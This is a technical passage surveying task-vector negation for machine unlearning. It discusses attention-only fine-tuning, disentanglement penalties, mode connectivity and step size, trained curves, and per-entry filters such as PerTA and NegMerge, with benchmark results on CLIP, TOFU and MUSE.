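Jin and colleagues fine-tune only the four weight matrices in each attention module and freeze everything else. They found that attention modules stay closer to the linear approximation than the whole network does, even though training does not enforce this. The edited model is an ordinary network and needs no second copy of the weights. Training took 10 minutes, compared with 18 for full fine-tuning. They also measured low disentanglement error over a wider range of coefficients than with ordinary or linearised fine-tuning.

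Adding eight vectors from attention-only training to ViT-B/32 gave 78.4 percent average accuracy, compared with 70.0 for ordinary fine-tuning. But Jin and colleagues got 77.8 when they trained the attention and feed-forward layers together, biases included. Those layers hold nearly all the network's weights, so most of the gain seems to come from freezing the small remainder rather than from restricting training to attention.

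*Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* adds a penalty to the fine-tuning loss for each layer's weight change $\Delta W$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ortho}}=\sum_{\text{layers}}\big\lVert \Delta W^{\top}\Delta W-I\big\rVert_F^2 .$$

The penalty is zero when the columns of $\Delta W$ are at right angles to each other and each has length 1. The penalty uses no information about other tasks. The argument is that weight changes with this structure will also tend to be at right angles to other tasks' vectors, and the similarities between task vectors did fall when the penalty was applied.

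Porrello, Buzzega and colleagues (2026), in *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature*, penalise the side effects directly. In a linearised model, adding or subtracting $\tau$ changes the output for an input $x$ by the size of $J(x)\tau$, where $J(x)$ holds the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. The average squared change over another task's data is

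$$\frac{1}{|D_t|}\sum_{x\in D_t}\lVert J(x)\tau\rVert^2=\tau^{\top}G_t\,\tau,\qquad G_t=\frac{1}{|D_t|}\sum_{x\in D_t}J(x)^{\top}J(x).$$

Once $G_t$ has been calculated, the fine-tuning no longer needs that task's data. But $G_t$ has a row and a column for every weight in the network, so Porrello and colleagues treat each layer separately and approximate its part of $G_t$. The approximation is the Kronecker product of two small matrices, one built from the layer's inputs and the other from gradients at its outputs. For a layer of 768 by 768 weights, this replaces about 350 billion numbers with 1.2 million.

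The method uses data only at an earlier stage, although it is called dataless. The owner of each dataset calculates the small matrices once and can then share them without sharing the data. Calculating the matrices for all eight tasks took 4 minutes, with 128 examples per task.

The next table shows target accuracy after negation, in percent. The top half comes from *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* and the bottom half from Porrello and colleagues. Their baselines differ, so results are comparable only within each half.

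| Training before the subtraction | ViT-B/32 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 25.1 | 18.1 |
| Attention only | 19.4 | 24.9 |
| Ordinary, with orthogonality penalty | 18.6 | 16.3 |
| Attention only, with orthogonality penalty | 15.7 | 14.7 |
| | | |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 20.4 | 18.1 |
| Linearised | 9.3 | 7.5 |
| Linearised, with curvature penalty | 3.4 | 3.5 |

Attention-only training improved results on the smaller model but worsened them on the larger one, possibly because the step size was too small. On ViT-L/14, the attention-only edit kept almost 99 percent of the original ImageNet accuracy, so the 95 percent rule would have allowed a considerably larger $\lambda$. If the search stopped at 1, as it did in the paper's addition tests, it would not have tried those larger values.

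The orthogonality penalty's 10-point gain on ViT-L/14 is relative to attention-only training, the weakest method on that model. The penalty alone gained less than 2 points relative to ordinary fine-tuning, and it gained nothing on linearised fine-tuning.

Some of the penalty's effect may come simply from making the vector longer. The usual recipe for these tests takes 2,000 steps at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, which moves each weight by roughly 0.02 at most. The change to a column of 768 weights then has a length of about 0.55 at most, and the penalty pulls that length up towards 1. If $\lambda$ can't exceed 1, a longer vector allows a larger change to the model's weights.

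The curvature penalty gives the lowest target accuracy by far, and on ViT-B/32 it also preserves more ImageNet accuracy than linearised training alone (62.4 percent compared with 60.5). Porrello and colleagues note that their method avoids storing ImageNet for the penalty, which implies that the penalty used ImageNet's matrices. If so, the control task was one of the abilities the training was meant to protect, and the result is weaker evidence about abilities the penalty did not cover.

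Under the benchmark, lower scores count as better, but 3.4 percent is not necessarily better than 9.3 percent. Guessing would score about 5 percent on these eight tasks, as the randomly initialised networks did. A score below chance suggests that part of the ability survives, as with MNIST in the original experiments.

All of these negation results are for CLIP. Porrello and colleagues also tried their penalty on T5-base, a small language model, but only for adding vectors. Using the penalty to remove facts would mean calculating $G_t$ on the retain set, for example on questions about the other TOFU authors, and penalising any change to those answers. If the gradients for the target and retain questions are nearly the same, the penalty will also stop the copy from learning the target facts, and the task vector will contain little worth subtracting.

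## Linear mode connectivity and the size of the step

A task vector sets the direction of an edit, but the engineer still has to choose the step size. A common reason for trusting straight-line moves in weight space is linear mode connectivity, the property that loss stays low along the straight line between two trained models. This is a good reason to average two models but a much weaker one for subtracting a task vector, because the edited model doesn't lie between the original and the fine-tuned copy.

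### The barrier between two trained models

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, trained pairs of image classifiers from the same starting weights. The two copies differed only in the order of the training images and the random distortions applied to them. The researchers then tested 30 evenly spaced models on the line between the trained copies and calculated the error barrier,

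$$B(\theta_1,\theta_2)=\max_{0\le\alpha\le 1}E\big(\alpha\theta_1+(1-\alpha)\theta_2\big)-\tfrac12\big[E(\theta_1)+E(\theta_2)\big],$$

where $E$ is the percentage of images that a model gets wrong. They counted two models as linearly connected if the barrier was below 2 points. *Model Merging* defines a loss barrier in the same way, with loss in place of error.

When the copies started from random weights, only the smallest network, a digit reader, passed the test. For the others, error near the middle of the line rose to the level of random guessing, even though both ends were accurate. The barrier disappeared if the copies separated later in training. For a small network on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs of ten kinds of object, separating after 3 percent of the training run was enough. For a larger network on ImageNet, it took 20 percent.

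A pre-trained model is long past that stage, so copies fine-tuned from it should be connected. Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang reported in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (2020) that models fine-tuned from the same pre-trained weights stay in one basin, a region of low loss with no barriers inside it. *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm* (2024) reports that averaging the weights of two copies fine-tuned on different tasks often gives a model whose internal features are close to the average of the two copies' features.

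Fine-tuned copies of a model can share a basin and still be in quite different places. Park and Cho repeated low-rank fine-tuning runs on the same model and task with new random seeds. The cosine similarity between the resulting weight changes was only 0.14 to 0.24, so the direction in which negation moves the weights depends heavily on the random seed.

The barrier formula also works badly on a forget set, because fine-tuning is supposed to make the losses at the two ends unequal. If the original has a loss of 2.0 and the copy 0.5, the average is 1.25, so the formula gives a barrier of at least 0.75 even when the loss falls smoothly all the way. Cheng and Amiri (2026), in *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*, compare each point with the straight line between the two end losses instead:

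$$L\big((1-t)\theta_1+t\theta_2\big)\le(1-t)L(\theta_1)+tL(\theta_2)\quad\text{for all }0\le t\le1.$$

### Stepping past the original model

Let $\varphi(s)=L(\theta+s\tau)$ be the forget loss along the line. With continued fine-tuning, the original model is at $s=0$, the fine-tuned copy is at $s=1$, and negation moves to $s=-\lambda$. Connectivity describes the loss between 0 and 1 and doesn't limit it at $-\lambda$. The gradient argument guarantees only that the loss rises briefly as $s$ decreases from 0. For example, the loss could fall linearly from 2.0 at the original model to 0.5 at the fine-tuned copy, but in the other direction rise briefly and then fall to 1.0 at $s=-1$. There would be no barrier between the trained models, yet negating with $\lambda=1$ would make the model better at the target.

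Convexity would rule this out. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. The original model lies between the edited model and the copy, since

$$0=\frac{1}{1+\lambda}(-\lambda)+\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}(1),$$

so convexity from $-\lambda$ to 1 gives

$$\varphi(0)\le\frac{\varphi(-\lambda)+\lambda\varphi(1)}{1+\lambda}.$$

Rearranging gives a minimum for the forget loss after the edit:

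$$\varphi(-\lambda)\ge\varphi(0)+\lambda\big(\varphi(0)-\varphi(1)\big).$$

With $\varphi(0)=2.0$, $\varphi(1)=0.5$ and $\lambda=1$, the edited model's forget loss is at least 3.5. The typical probability of a correct token is about 61 percent for the copy, 14 percent for the original and no more than 3 percent for the edited model.

The guarantee is weak when fine-tuning lowers the loss only slightly. Suppose the original model has already memorised the text, with a loss of 0.05, and further training lowers this to 0.01. The bound at $\lambda=1$ is then 0.09, and $\lambda$ would have to be about 49 for the bound to reach 2.0. The bound also sets no upper limit on the forget loss.

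Low barriers don't establish that the forget loss is convex. It would be convex along every line if the scores that a network gives to the possible answers were linear functions of the weights, because the usual loss is a convex function of those scores. A real network leaves the linear range, so an engineer would have to check for convexity by evaluating the forget loss at a few points between $-\lambda$ and 1. Accuracy is a poor substitute for the loss here because it can't fall below zero, so it flattens out even if the loss keeps rising.

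With separate fine-tuning, the vector comes from an earlier checkpoint, so $\theta+\tau$ is not a model that anyone trained, and the forget loss there is not the loss of the fine-tuned copy. The other end of the line, $\theta-\tau$, matters more. In the additive idealisation of Cai and colleagues, it is the retrained model, so the whole edit takes place between two models fine-tuned from one checkpoint, where connectivity is likely to hold. That would make the intermediate models safer to use, but it wouldn't show that the subtraction ends near the retrained model.

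### The cost on retained data

The loss on retained data after a small step is approximately

$$L_r(\theta-\lambda\tau)\approx L_r(\theta)-\lambda\,\nabla L_r(\theta)^{\top}\tau+\frac{\lambda^2}{2}\,\tau^{\top}H\tau,$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the retained loss. Near a minimum the gradient is almost zero, which leaves a cost of $\lambda^2\tau^{\top}H\tau/2$. Doubling the step then does four times the damage.

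Suppose a full step adds 1.5 to the forget loss and 0.2 to the retained loss. If the forget loss rises in proportion to $\lambda$ and the retained loss in proportion to $\lambda^2$, a half step adds 0.75 to the forget loss and 0.05 to the retained loss. The ratio of forgetting to damage doubles from 7.5 to 15, so the first part of the step is the most selective. The ratio keeps rising as $\lambda$ approaches zero, where the edit does nothing, so an engineer also needs to decide how much forgetting is enough.

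This advantage depends on the forget loss having a clear slope at the original weights. A model that has memorised the forget set is near a minimum on that data too, so both losses start to rise as $\lambda^2$. Halving a small step then divides both the forgetting and the damage by four, so selectivity stays the same. Small steps therefore suit image models with room to improve on the target much better than models that have just been fine-tuned on the text they must forget, as in TOFU and MUSE.

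### Measured sweeps of λ

Park and Cho provide a useful test, though their main method differs from ordinary negation. They record how fine-tuning one CLIP-type model changes the similarity between images and class names, then calculate a change to the last layer of another model that would produce the opposite shift. They scale this change by $\lambda$.

On average over six models and eight tasks, the edit with $\lambda=0.5$ lowered target accuracy by 23.0 points and control accuracy by 1.0 point on CIFAR-100 and 1.7 on ImageNet. With $\lambda=1$, the drops were 35.2 points on the target, 4.5 on CIFAR-100 and 6.7 on ImageNet. The second half of the step therefore lowered target accuracy about half as much as the first half did, but lowered control accuracy roughly three times as much. In a longer sweep on four of the models, control accuracy fell about as fast as target accuracy beyond $\lambda=1$.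 Raising $\lambda$ from 2 to 4 lowered target accuracy by another 8 points, from 15.4 to 7.3 percent, and CIFAR-100 accuracy by about 25 points.

These edits change one layer and carry information between models, so we can't tell from them how ordinary negation behaves. Park and Cho also repeated their test of ordinary negation on those four models at other values of $\lambda$. The table shows the average changes, in percentage points, for ordinary negation and for the last-layer edit using each model's own information.

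| Edit | $\lambda$ | Target | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 0.5 | −24.8 | −0.4 | −1.1 |
| Last layer | 1.0 | −36.3 | −2.7 | −4.2 |
| Last layer | 1.5 | −42.4 | −6.6 | −9.8 |
| Ordinary negation | 0.5 | −22.0 | −4.2 | −0.6 |
| Ordinary negation | 1.0 | −30.1 | −13.4 | −1.6 |
| Ordinary negation | 1.5 | −35.7 | −22.7 | −2.9 |

For the last-layer edit, the drop in ImageNet accuracy closely follows the quadratic rule. Scaling the 4.2-point drop at $\lambda=1$ by $\lambda^2$ predicts drops of 1.05 points at $\lambda=0.5$ and 16.8 at $\lambda=2$, and the measured drops are 1.08 and 17.05. The rule overestimates the drop for very large steps. At $\lambda=4$, it predicts 67 points, but the measured drop is 44.

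Under ordinary negation, damage grew more slowly than the square of $\lambda$. Doubling $\lambda$ from 0.5 to 1 multiplied the damage by 3.2 on CIFAR-100 and 2.6 on ImageNet, whereas quadratic growth would multiply it by 4. A nonzero slope in the damage at the original weights would explain this, and there is good reason to expect one because these models were not trained specifically to classify either control set.

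The fine-tuned copies can be used to estimate that slope, because a copy sits on the same line at $\lambda=-1$. At an exact minimum, adding and subtracting the vector would do equal damage. In Park and Cho's results, adding it lowered CIFAR-100 accuracy by 7.1 points and subtracting it lowered accuracy by 13.4. Fitting $a\lambda+b\lambda^2$ to those two figures gives $a\approx3.15$ and $b\approx10.3$, which predicts a drop of 4.1 points at $\lambda=0.5$, against a measured 4.2. The same calculation for ImageNet predicts 0.55, against a measured 0.59. At $\lambda=1.5$ the CIFAR-100 prediction is about 5 points too high, so the approximation fails there. The theory concerns loss, and these are accuracies averaged over many tasks, so the close fit may be partly luck.

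The choice of control dataset also affects how large a step seems reasonable. For each point of accuracy lost on CIFAR-100, ordinary negation removed 5.3 points of target accuracy in the first half of the step but only 0.9 in the second. For each point lost on ImageNet, it removed about 37 points in the first half and 8 in the second. An engineer using ImageNet as the control would therefore continue to $\lambda=1$, while one using CIFAR-100 would stop near 0.5.

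Ilharco and colleagues chose the largest $\lambda$ that kept control accuracy above a limit. Park and Cho recommend the smallest $\lambda$ that removes enough of the target, which is the better rule if the damage grows faster than the forgetting. When they applied the transferred edit at $\lambda=1$, one model lost 27.6 points on the targets and 1.9 on CIFAR-100, while another lost 38.2 and 8.1, so a coefficient tuned on one model may be a poor choice for another.

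### Replacing the line with a trained curve

Shi and Wang (2026), in *Exploring Nonlinear Pathway in Parameter Space for Machine Unlearning*, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference, argue that subtraction fails because a straight step also affects retained data. Their method, mode connectivity unlearning, searches along a curve. One end is the original model $\theta$, and the other is a model $\theta_p$ that some existing method has already made to forget. A third set of weights, $\theta_c$, bends the path between them:

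$$\gamma(t)=(1-t)^2\theta+2t(1-t)\theta_c+t^2\theta_p,\qquad 0\le t\le1.$$

Only $\theta_c$ is trained. For each batch, the method picks a random $t$, builds the model at that point on the curve and updates $\theta_c$ to lower

$$\mathbb{E}_{t}\big[L(D_r;\gamma(t))-\beta L(D_f;\gamma(t))\big].$$

$D_r$ and $D_f$ are the retain and forget sets, and $\beta$ sets the weight given to forgetting. One version adjusts $\beta$ during training and sets it to zero once accuracy on the forget set is low enough. Shi and Wang also freeze the groups of weights that matter most for the retain set. After training, they test two points on the curve and estimate which $t$ between 0.75 and 1 gives the best model.

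The next table shows the average gap from a retrained model, in percentage points, across several accuracies and a membership-inference score. A smaller gap is better. The far end of the curve comes from a version of gradient difference.

| Data to forget | Negation | Best other baseline | Trained curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of CIFAR-10 | 6.10 | 2.70 | 1.00 |
| One class of CIFAR-10 | 45.72 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
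| 10% of ImageNet-100 | 1.04 | 1.16 | 0.65 |
| One class of ImageNet-100 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.07 |
| 10% of Tiny-ImageNet | 24.34 | 8.65 | 5.67 |

The curve beats negation in every comparison, but negation's results vary widely. Negation was the best of the simpler methods at forgetting a random tenth of ImageNet-100, but it failed at forgetting one class of CIFAR-10. The model still classified about 75 percent of the training images from that class correctly, and its test accuracy on the other classes was about 8 points lower than after retraining. Shi and Wang tuned the coefficient extensively and found that class-wise forgetting was either too weak or too destructive. They fine-tuned the copy from a model that already classified the training images almost perfectly. Fine-tuning on memorised data produces small vectors, which may have contributed to the failure.

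It is less clear that the benefit comes from leaving the straight line. The curve method trains on the forget set and part of the retain set, while negation doesn't use the retain set. On one class of CIFAR-10, *SalUn* does practically as well as the curve method without following a curve. Shi and Wang also tried a path made of two straight segments that meet at a trained point. Its gap on 10 percent of CIFAR-10 was 1.03, compared with 1.00 for the smooth curve. The trained middle point seems to matter much more than the shape of the path.

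A single straight step from the original model could reach any given model on the curve. At $t=0.8$, for example, the weights are 4 percent $\theta$, 32 percent $\theta_c$ and 64 percent $\theta_p$, and subtracting the right vector from $\theta$ would give exactly the same model. Training has produced a better model, which doesn't lie in the direction given by an ordinary task vector.

Shi and Wang's direct test of linear interpolation has a similar problem. They interpolated between the original model and models unlearned by fine-tuning on the retain set, random relabelling or gradient ascent. No intermediate model did better than the fully unlearned one, which they attribute to loss barriers. But all three unlearned models were still too accurate on the forget set, at 96 percent or higher compared with about 89 percent after retraining. Moving back towards the original could hardly make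 them forget more, whether or not there was a barrier. Interpolation worked well for Ilharco and colleagues because their gradient-ascent model had gone much too far.

The extra training also makes the curve slower than negation. On 10 percent of CIFAR-10, negation took 0.7 minutes, the curve took 6.8 and full retraining took 106. The two methods can be combined, and starting the curve from a negated model nearly halved negation's gap, from 6.10 to 3.30. All of these tests used image classifiers.

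### Connections between unlearned models

Cheng and Amiri (July 2026) use connectivity to compare models, mostly language models, after unlearning. They start from one original model and unlearn the same data twice, changing the random seed, the order of the examples, the optimiser or the unlearning method between runs. They then train a curve between the two resulting models and test 16 points along it. The loss on the retained data should stay at or below a straight line drawn between its values at the two ends, and the loss on the forgotten data should stay at or above the corresponding line.

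The requirement on the forget loss is in tension with the convexity that would justify negation. On a straight path, a convex forget loss lies at or below the line between its end values, so a model halfway between two models that have both forgotten a text could partly remember it.

Runs that differed only in their random seed were usually easy to connect. The largest barrier on the forget-set scores averaged 3.0 points. The average rose to 8.8 when only one run presented its examples in a planned order, and to 8.1 when one optimiser used second derivatives and the other didn't. Cheng and Amiri conclude that these choices can lead unlearning into different basins.

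However, a smooth path does not show that unlearning succeeded. For some methods, including gradient ascent and RMU, smooth curves could connect two poor models. On TOFU, the largest barrier fell from 18.1 for a one-billion-weight model with 1 percent of the data to forget to zero for an eight-billion-weight model with 10 percent to forget, while unlearning quality got worse. Models on the same smooth path can also differ in how well they protect privacy. With RMU on the MUSE news articles, recitation and question answering hardly changed along the curve, but privacy leakage ranged from −100 to +100.

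Cheng and Amiri also examined straight lines from the original model to the unlearned ones. Most of the forgetting occurred in the later part of the line, and verbatim recitation declined before the ability to answer questions did. This late forgetting would be expected if the original model sits near a minimum of the loss on the forget set. It also suggests caution in applying the image results to language models. In Park and Cho's sweep, half a step of ordinary negation produced 73 percent of the forgetting of a full step, but half a step on memorised text might produce very little.

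For most unlearned models, forgetting scores did not change smoothly along the straight line between their weights and the retrained model's, even when general performance was similar. On TOFU, only NPO came close to a smooth connection. This suggests that the other methods reach their scores in a different way from retraining, though a barrier along the line doesn't by itself show whether the facts are still in the weights.

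Task-vector negation was not among the methods they compared. For two negated models, a straight path has a simple meaning:

$$(1-t)(\theta-\lambda\tau_1)+t(\theta-\lambda\tau_2)=\theta-\lambda\big[(1-t)\tau_1+t\tau_2\big].$$

Every point on the line between the two edited models is the original model minus a weighted average of the two task vectors. If the two vectors have the same length and a cosine similarity of 0.2, their equal average is about 23 percent shorter than either one. The model in the middle therefore gets a smaller edit, and a fair comparison would require a larger $\lambda$ for it.

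## Collateral damage to shared skills, and filtering the vector entry by entry

A linear model with two weights is enough to show how subtraction harms retained knowledge. Each input is a pair of numbers, and the model multiplies each number by its weight and adds the results. The forget input is (1, 0), the retain input is (0.6, 0.8), and both should give an output of 1. Only the weights (1, 0.5) do this, so the original model has those weights. The earlier checkpoint has weights (0, 0).

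Gradient descent on the squared error moves the weights only in the direction of the training inputs. Training the checkpoint on the forget input alone therefore ends at (1, 0), which is also the task vector. Training it on the retain input alone ends at (0.6, 0.8), which is the retrained model.

| Model | Weights | Forget output | Retain output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 0.5) | 1 | 1 |
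| Negation, $\lambda = 1$ | (0, 0.5) | 0 | 0.4 |
| Negation, $\lambda = 0.5$ | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Retrained | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 1 |

Full subtraction harms both outputs. It lowers the retain output from 1 to 0.4 and the forget output to 0, below the 0.6 that a model never trained on the forget input would give. Because the two inputs overlap, training on one also teaches part of the other, and removing one removes part of the other.

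A smaller coefficient only trades one error for the other. With $\lambda = 0.4$, the forget output is exactly right at 0.6, but the retain output is 0.76. No value of $\lambda$ reproduces the retrained model, because the second weight would have to rise from 0.5 to 0.8 and the task vector's second entry is zero.

The example also violates the additive assumption that the original model is the checkpoint plus one change for each dataset. The two separate changes add up to (1.6, 0.8), but joint training stops at (1, 0.5). Both datasets need a larger first weight, and a single increase serves them both. Tang, Tan and Khanna (2026) also reject the additive assumption in *Unmerge*, and they measure the overlap between two datasets in the network's activations.

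### What subtraction damages on TOFU

Cai and colleagues found signs of this kind of overlap in a language model, where many of the largest changes from negation also raise the loss on the retain set. When they plotted the task vector against the retain-set gradient, the relation differed from weight to weight. They concluded that one coefficient for the whole vector would not be enough, because a smaller $\lambda$ shrinks harmful and useful entries by the same proportion.

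They then measured word overlap with the correct answers separately for the forgotten authors, the retained fictional authors, real authors and world facts. Plain negation largely preserved knowledge of real authors and world facts, which the model had learned in pre-training. It did much worse on the retained fictional authors, which the model had learned in the same fine-tuning run as the forgotten ones. When the task was to forget 5 or 10 percent of the data, overlap on those authors fell far below the retrained model's.

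Similarity between the facts explains part of this pattern, but the starting point of the subtraction probably matters too. World facts are a lenient control because the earlier checkpoint already contained them and contained nothing about the fictional authors. An edit that moves the model back towards that checkpoint could erase every fictional author and leave the world facts intact.

Plain negation cut extraction strength on the retain set from 0.737 for the original Llama-3.2 1B to 0.358 when removing 2 authors, 0.148 for 10 and 0.114 for 20. Model utility fell less, from 0.599 to 0.451 with 20 authors, because that score also covers real authors and world facts and gives credit for answers that are roughly right.

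*From Facts to Personas* (2026) reports similar interference in models trained to play several characters. It attributes this to the characters sharing one small set of trainable dimensions, so that subtracting one character's weight change also disturbs the others.

### Weighting each entry by its gradients

Per-parameter task arithmetic (PerTA), the method of Cai and colleagues, gives every entry of the task vector its own coefficient.

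1. Fine-tune the earlier checkpoint $\theta_0$ on the forget set and take the difference, $\tau = \theta_{\text{fgt}} - \theta_0$.
2. At $\theta_0$, compute the gradient of the loss on the forget set, $g_f$, and on the retain set, $g_r$. This step changes no weights.
3. For each weight $i$, calculate
$$c_i = \frac{|g_{f,i}| + \epsilon}{|g_{f,i}| + |g_{r,i}| + 2\epsilon},$$
where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.
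4. Subtract $c_i\tau_i$ from weight $i$ of the original model.

A second version squares the gradients before comparing them, which pushes the coefficients closer to 0 or 1. If the retain gradient for a weight is three times the forget gradient, the first version subtracts 25 percent of that weight's entry and the squared version subtracts 10 percent. If the forget gradient is three times as large, they subtract 75 and 90 percent.

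PerTA doesn't help in the two-weight example because the task vector has only one nonzero entry. PerTA multiplies that entry by 0.625, which is the same as choosing $\lambda = 0.625$. But suppose the inputs overlap exactly as much as before, with (0.8, 0.6) as the forget input and (0, 1) as the retain input. The original model is now (0.5, 1), the task vector is (0.8, 0.6), and full subtraction again gives outputs of 0 and 0.4.

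In this version the retain input uses only the second weight. PerTA subtracts the whole first entry and 37.5 percent of the second, which gives a forget output of 0.225 and a retain output of 0.775. A single $\lambda$ that kept the retain output at 0.775 would leave the forget output at 0.625. Subtracting the right amount from the first weight alone would reproduce the retrained model. An entry-by-entry filter can therefore work very well when the skills to keep and the knowledge being removed depend on different weights, but it can't separate them when they depend on the same weights.

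### How much of the gain comes from the filter

Cai and colleagues compared PerTA with cruder ways of weakening the vector. The table shows their results for Llama-3.2 1B on forgetting 5 percent of TOFU. Forget quality is on a log scale, where 0 is best.

| Edit | Forget quality | Extraction, forget set | Extraction, retain set | Model utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | −11.8 | 0.727 | 0.737 | 0.599 |
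| Retrained model | 0.0 | 0.063 | 0.746 | 0.599 |
| Plain negation | −5.6 | 0.049 | 0.148 | 0.478 |
| Smallest entries removed | −5.3 | 0.049 | 0.155 | 0.484 |
| Random coefficients | −7.3 | 0.252 | 0.346 | 0.526 |
| Constant coefficient, 0.5 | −1.3 | 0.090 | 0.396 | 0.560 |
| PerTA | −0.7 | 0.069 | 0.310 | 0.546 |
| PerTA, squared gradients | −0.3 | 0.077 | 0.348 | 0.553 |

Both versions of PerTA bring forget quality close to 0 and do well against several optimisation-based methods. On the authors the model was supposed to remember, they keep more than twice as much extraction strength as plain negation, but less than half as much as the retrained model. The filter therefore reduces the collateral damage, but much of it remains.

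The constant-coefficient row shows that halving the vector, which uses no gradients, retains more than either version of PerTA but forgets somewhat less. Interpolating between the results for coefficients of 0.5 and 1 suggests that a constant that retained 0.310 would leave an extraction strength of about 0.076 on the forget set, compared with 0.069 for PerTA. On the 10 percent task, the same method gives an estimate of 0.074, compared with 0.071 for PerTA. So on the larger tasks, most of PerTA's improvement in extraction strength comes from subtracting less, and choosing the entries adds only a little.

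The choice of entries matters more on the 1 percent task, where the squared version retained 0.600 and left 0.085 of the target, while the constant retained 0.611 and left 0.116. PerTA also has better forget quality than the constant on all three tasks, although 0.5 isn't necessarily the best constant. Cai and colleagues found that a well-chosen constant gives reasonable results but that the results change sharply with its value. PerTA replaces that tuning with two gradient computations, which may be its main practical advantage.

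Removing the smallest entries changed almost nothing, because small entries do little harm. Cai and colleagues found the conflict with retained knowledge in the largest entries, which is a reason for caution about filters that select entries by size alone. *CATA* (2026), for example, keeps only the top $k$ percent of each forget vector's entries, as part of a method meant to stop successive deletion requests from interfering with each other.

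The comparison with random coefficients probably doesn't test whether PerTA selects the right entries. Cai and colleagues describe the coefficients as uniform draws between 0 and 1 for the model's weights. With independent draws for about a billion entries, the differences would average out, and every run should behave much like one with a constant coefficient of 0.5. But extraction strength on the forget set had a standard deviation of 0.284 around a mean of 0.252. The runs probably drew far fewer numbers, perhaps one for each matrix or one for the whole model.

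Another variant replaces the gradients with their exponentials. Cai and colleagues consider it a successful design, but its scores are almost identical to the constant's on every task. Individual gradients are usually tiny, and the exponential of a tiny number is close to 1, so the formula gives nearly every entry a coefficient of about one half.

Raising the gradients to higher powers makes the filter behave more like an on-off switch. With the eighth power, extraction strength on the 5 percent task was high on the retain set (0.573) and low on the forget set (0.141), as intended, but forget quality fell back to −7.0. The model had stopped reciting most of the answers, though it probably still assigned many of them a higher probability than the false alternatives.

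PerTA scored about as well when it computed the gradients from one fifth of the examples as when it used all of them. On the 10 percent task, training the forget copy took 4.8 minutes, and computing the coefficients took 2.0 minutes with all the data or 0.4 with a fifth. Computing the gradients on the original model instead of the earlier checkpoint also gave broadly similar results, but the task vector still has to come from the checkpoint.

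### News articles and larger models

PerTA made a bigger difference on the MUSE news articles. In the benchmark's original tests, subtracting a vector from continued fine-tuning on these articles had almost no effect. Cai and colleagues fine-tuned from the earlier checkpoint at ten times the learning rate, and plain negation then severely damaged the model.

| Edit | Forget-set questions | Retain-set questions | Recitation |
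|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.644 | 0.555 | 0.579 |
| Retrained model | 0.328 | 0.560 | 0.202 |
| Plain negation | 0.011 | 0.023 | 0.109 |
| PerTA | 0.388 | 0.416 | 0.176 |
| PerTA, squared gradients | 0.385 | 0.464 | 0.191 |

After plain negation, the model answered a retained question about the half-life of a plutonium isotope with digits and broken phrases. With PerTA, it gave the correct answer, 24,000 years. However, the comparison does not include negation scaled by a constant coefficient $\lambda$. A vector trained at such a high learning rate may have been too long, and a smaller $\lambda$ might have preserved much of the same ability.

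For a question from the forget set about a tour guide in Rome, the PerTA models gave the name Alessandro Russo, with a different age in each version. Cai and colleagues count this as a success because a retrained model would also produce an invented answer. This fits the usual standard for unlearning, but an engineer who wants the model to answer "I don't know" would need a further step. Cai and colleagues suggest adding a task vector trained on such answers.

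On an eight-billion-weight Llama model, PerTA kept far more knowledge of the retained authors, with an extraction strength of 0.882 compared with 0.992 after retraining. It also left more of the target knowledge, at 0.164 compared with 0.074. The formula has no setting for how much to forget, so the balance between forgetting and retention can shift from one model to another.

### Where gradient weighting can go wrong

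PerTA uses the size of the average gradient to estimate how much a dataset depends on a weight. This fails when the gradients for different examples have opposite signs. If half of the retained questions have a gradient of +1 for some weight and the other half have −1, the average is zero, and PerTA treats the weight as irrelevant to all of them.

The squared version has the same problem, although Cai and colleagues present it as an approximation to the diagonal of the Fisher information, a standard measure of how sensitive a model's probabilities are to each weight. The Fisher diagonal averages the squared gradients of individual examples, which would give 1 in this case, whereas PerTA squares the average gradient, which gives 0. The final step of their derivation treats the two as interchangeable.

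The formula also ignores the signs of the gradients. The diagnosis was that subtraction often moves a weight in the direction that raises the retain-set loss, but PerTA weakens an entry whenever its retain gradient is large, even if subtracting the entry would lower that loss. Using the signs might recover some of the forgetting that PerTA loses. It would not fully fix the problem, because a gradient is only accurate for small changes in the weights, and subtracting the whole task vector is not a small change.

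The filter helps least on the hardest requests, where the forget and retain sets produce nearly the same gradients. Every coefficient is then close to one half, as Cai and colleagues point out, so PerTA has nearly the same effect as setting $\lambda$ to 0.5 but takes more computation. They expect the squared version to separate such entries better, but it also gives one half when the two gradients are equal.

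### Keeping entries whose sign agrees across copies

PerTA needs data from the retain set, which an engineer may not have. NegMerge, by Kim and colleagues, needs only the forget set. It uses all the copies of the model an engineer trains while tuning negation, instead of only the best one.

1. Fine-tune $n$ copies of the original model on the forget set with different training settings, and calculate their task vectors $\tau_1, \dots, \tau_n$.
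2. For each weight, check whether its entry has the same sign in all $n$ vectors. Set $m_i = 1$ if it does and $m_i = 0$ if it doesn't.
3. Average the vectors and delete the entries without agreement:
$$\tau_{\text{merged}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \tau_k \odot m,$$
where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry.
4. Choose $\lambda$ and subtract $\lambda\tau_{\text{merged}}$ from the original model.

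Suppose three copies change one weight by 0.001, 0.002 and 0.003, and another by 0.004, 0.003 and −0.001. Both entries average 0.002. NegMerge keeps the first and sets the second to zero.

Every copy trains on the same forget set, so a change that appears in all of them probably comes from that data. A change that reverses when the settings vary is more likely to come from the settings. If the signs were random, only about one entry in 500 million would have the same sign in all 30 copies. In the CLIP experiments, 5 to 10 percent of all entries passed the filter. Nearly half of the entries were zero from the start because Kim and colleagues had frozen the attention layers, so the filter kept roughly 10 to 18 percent of the entries that training could change.

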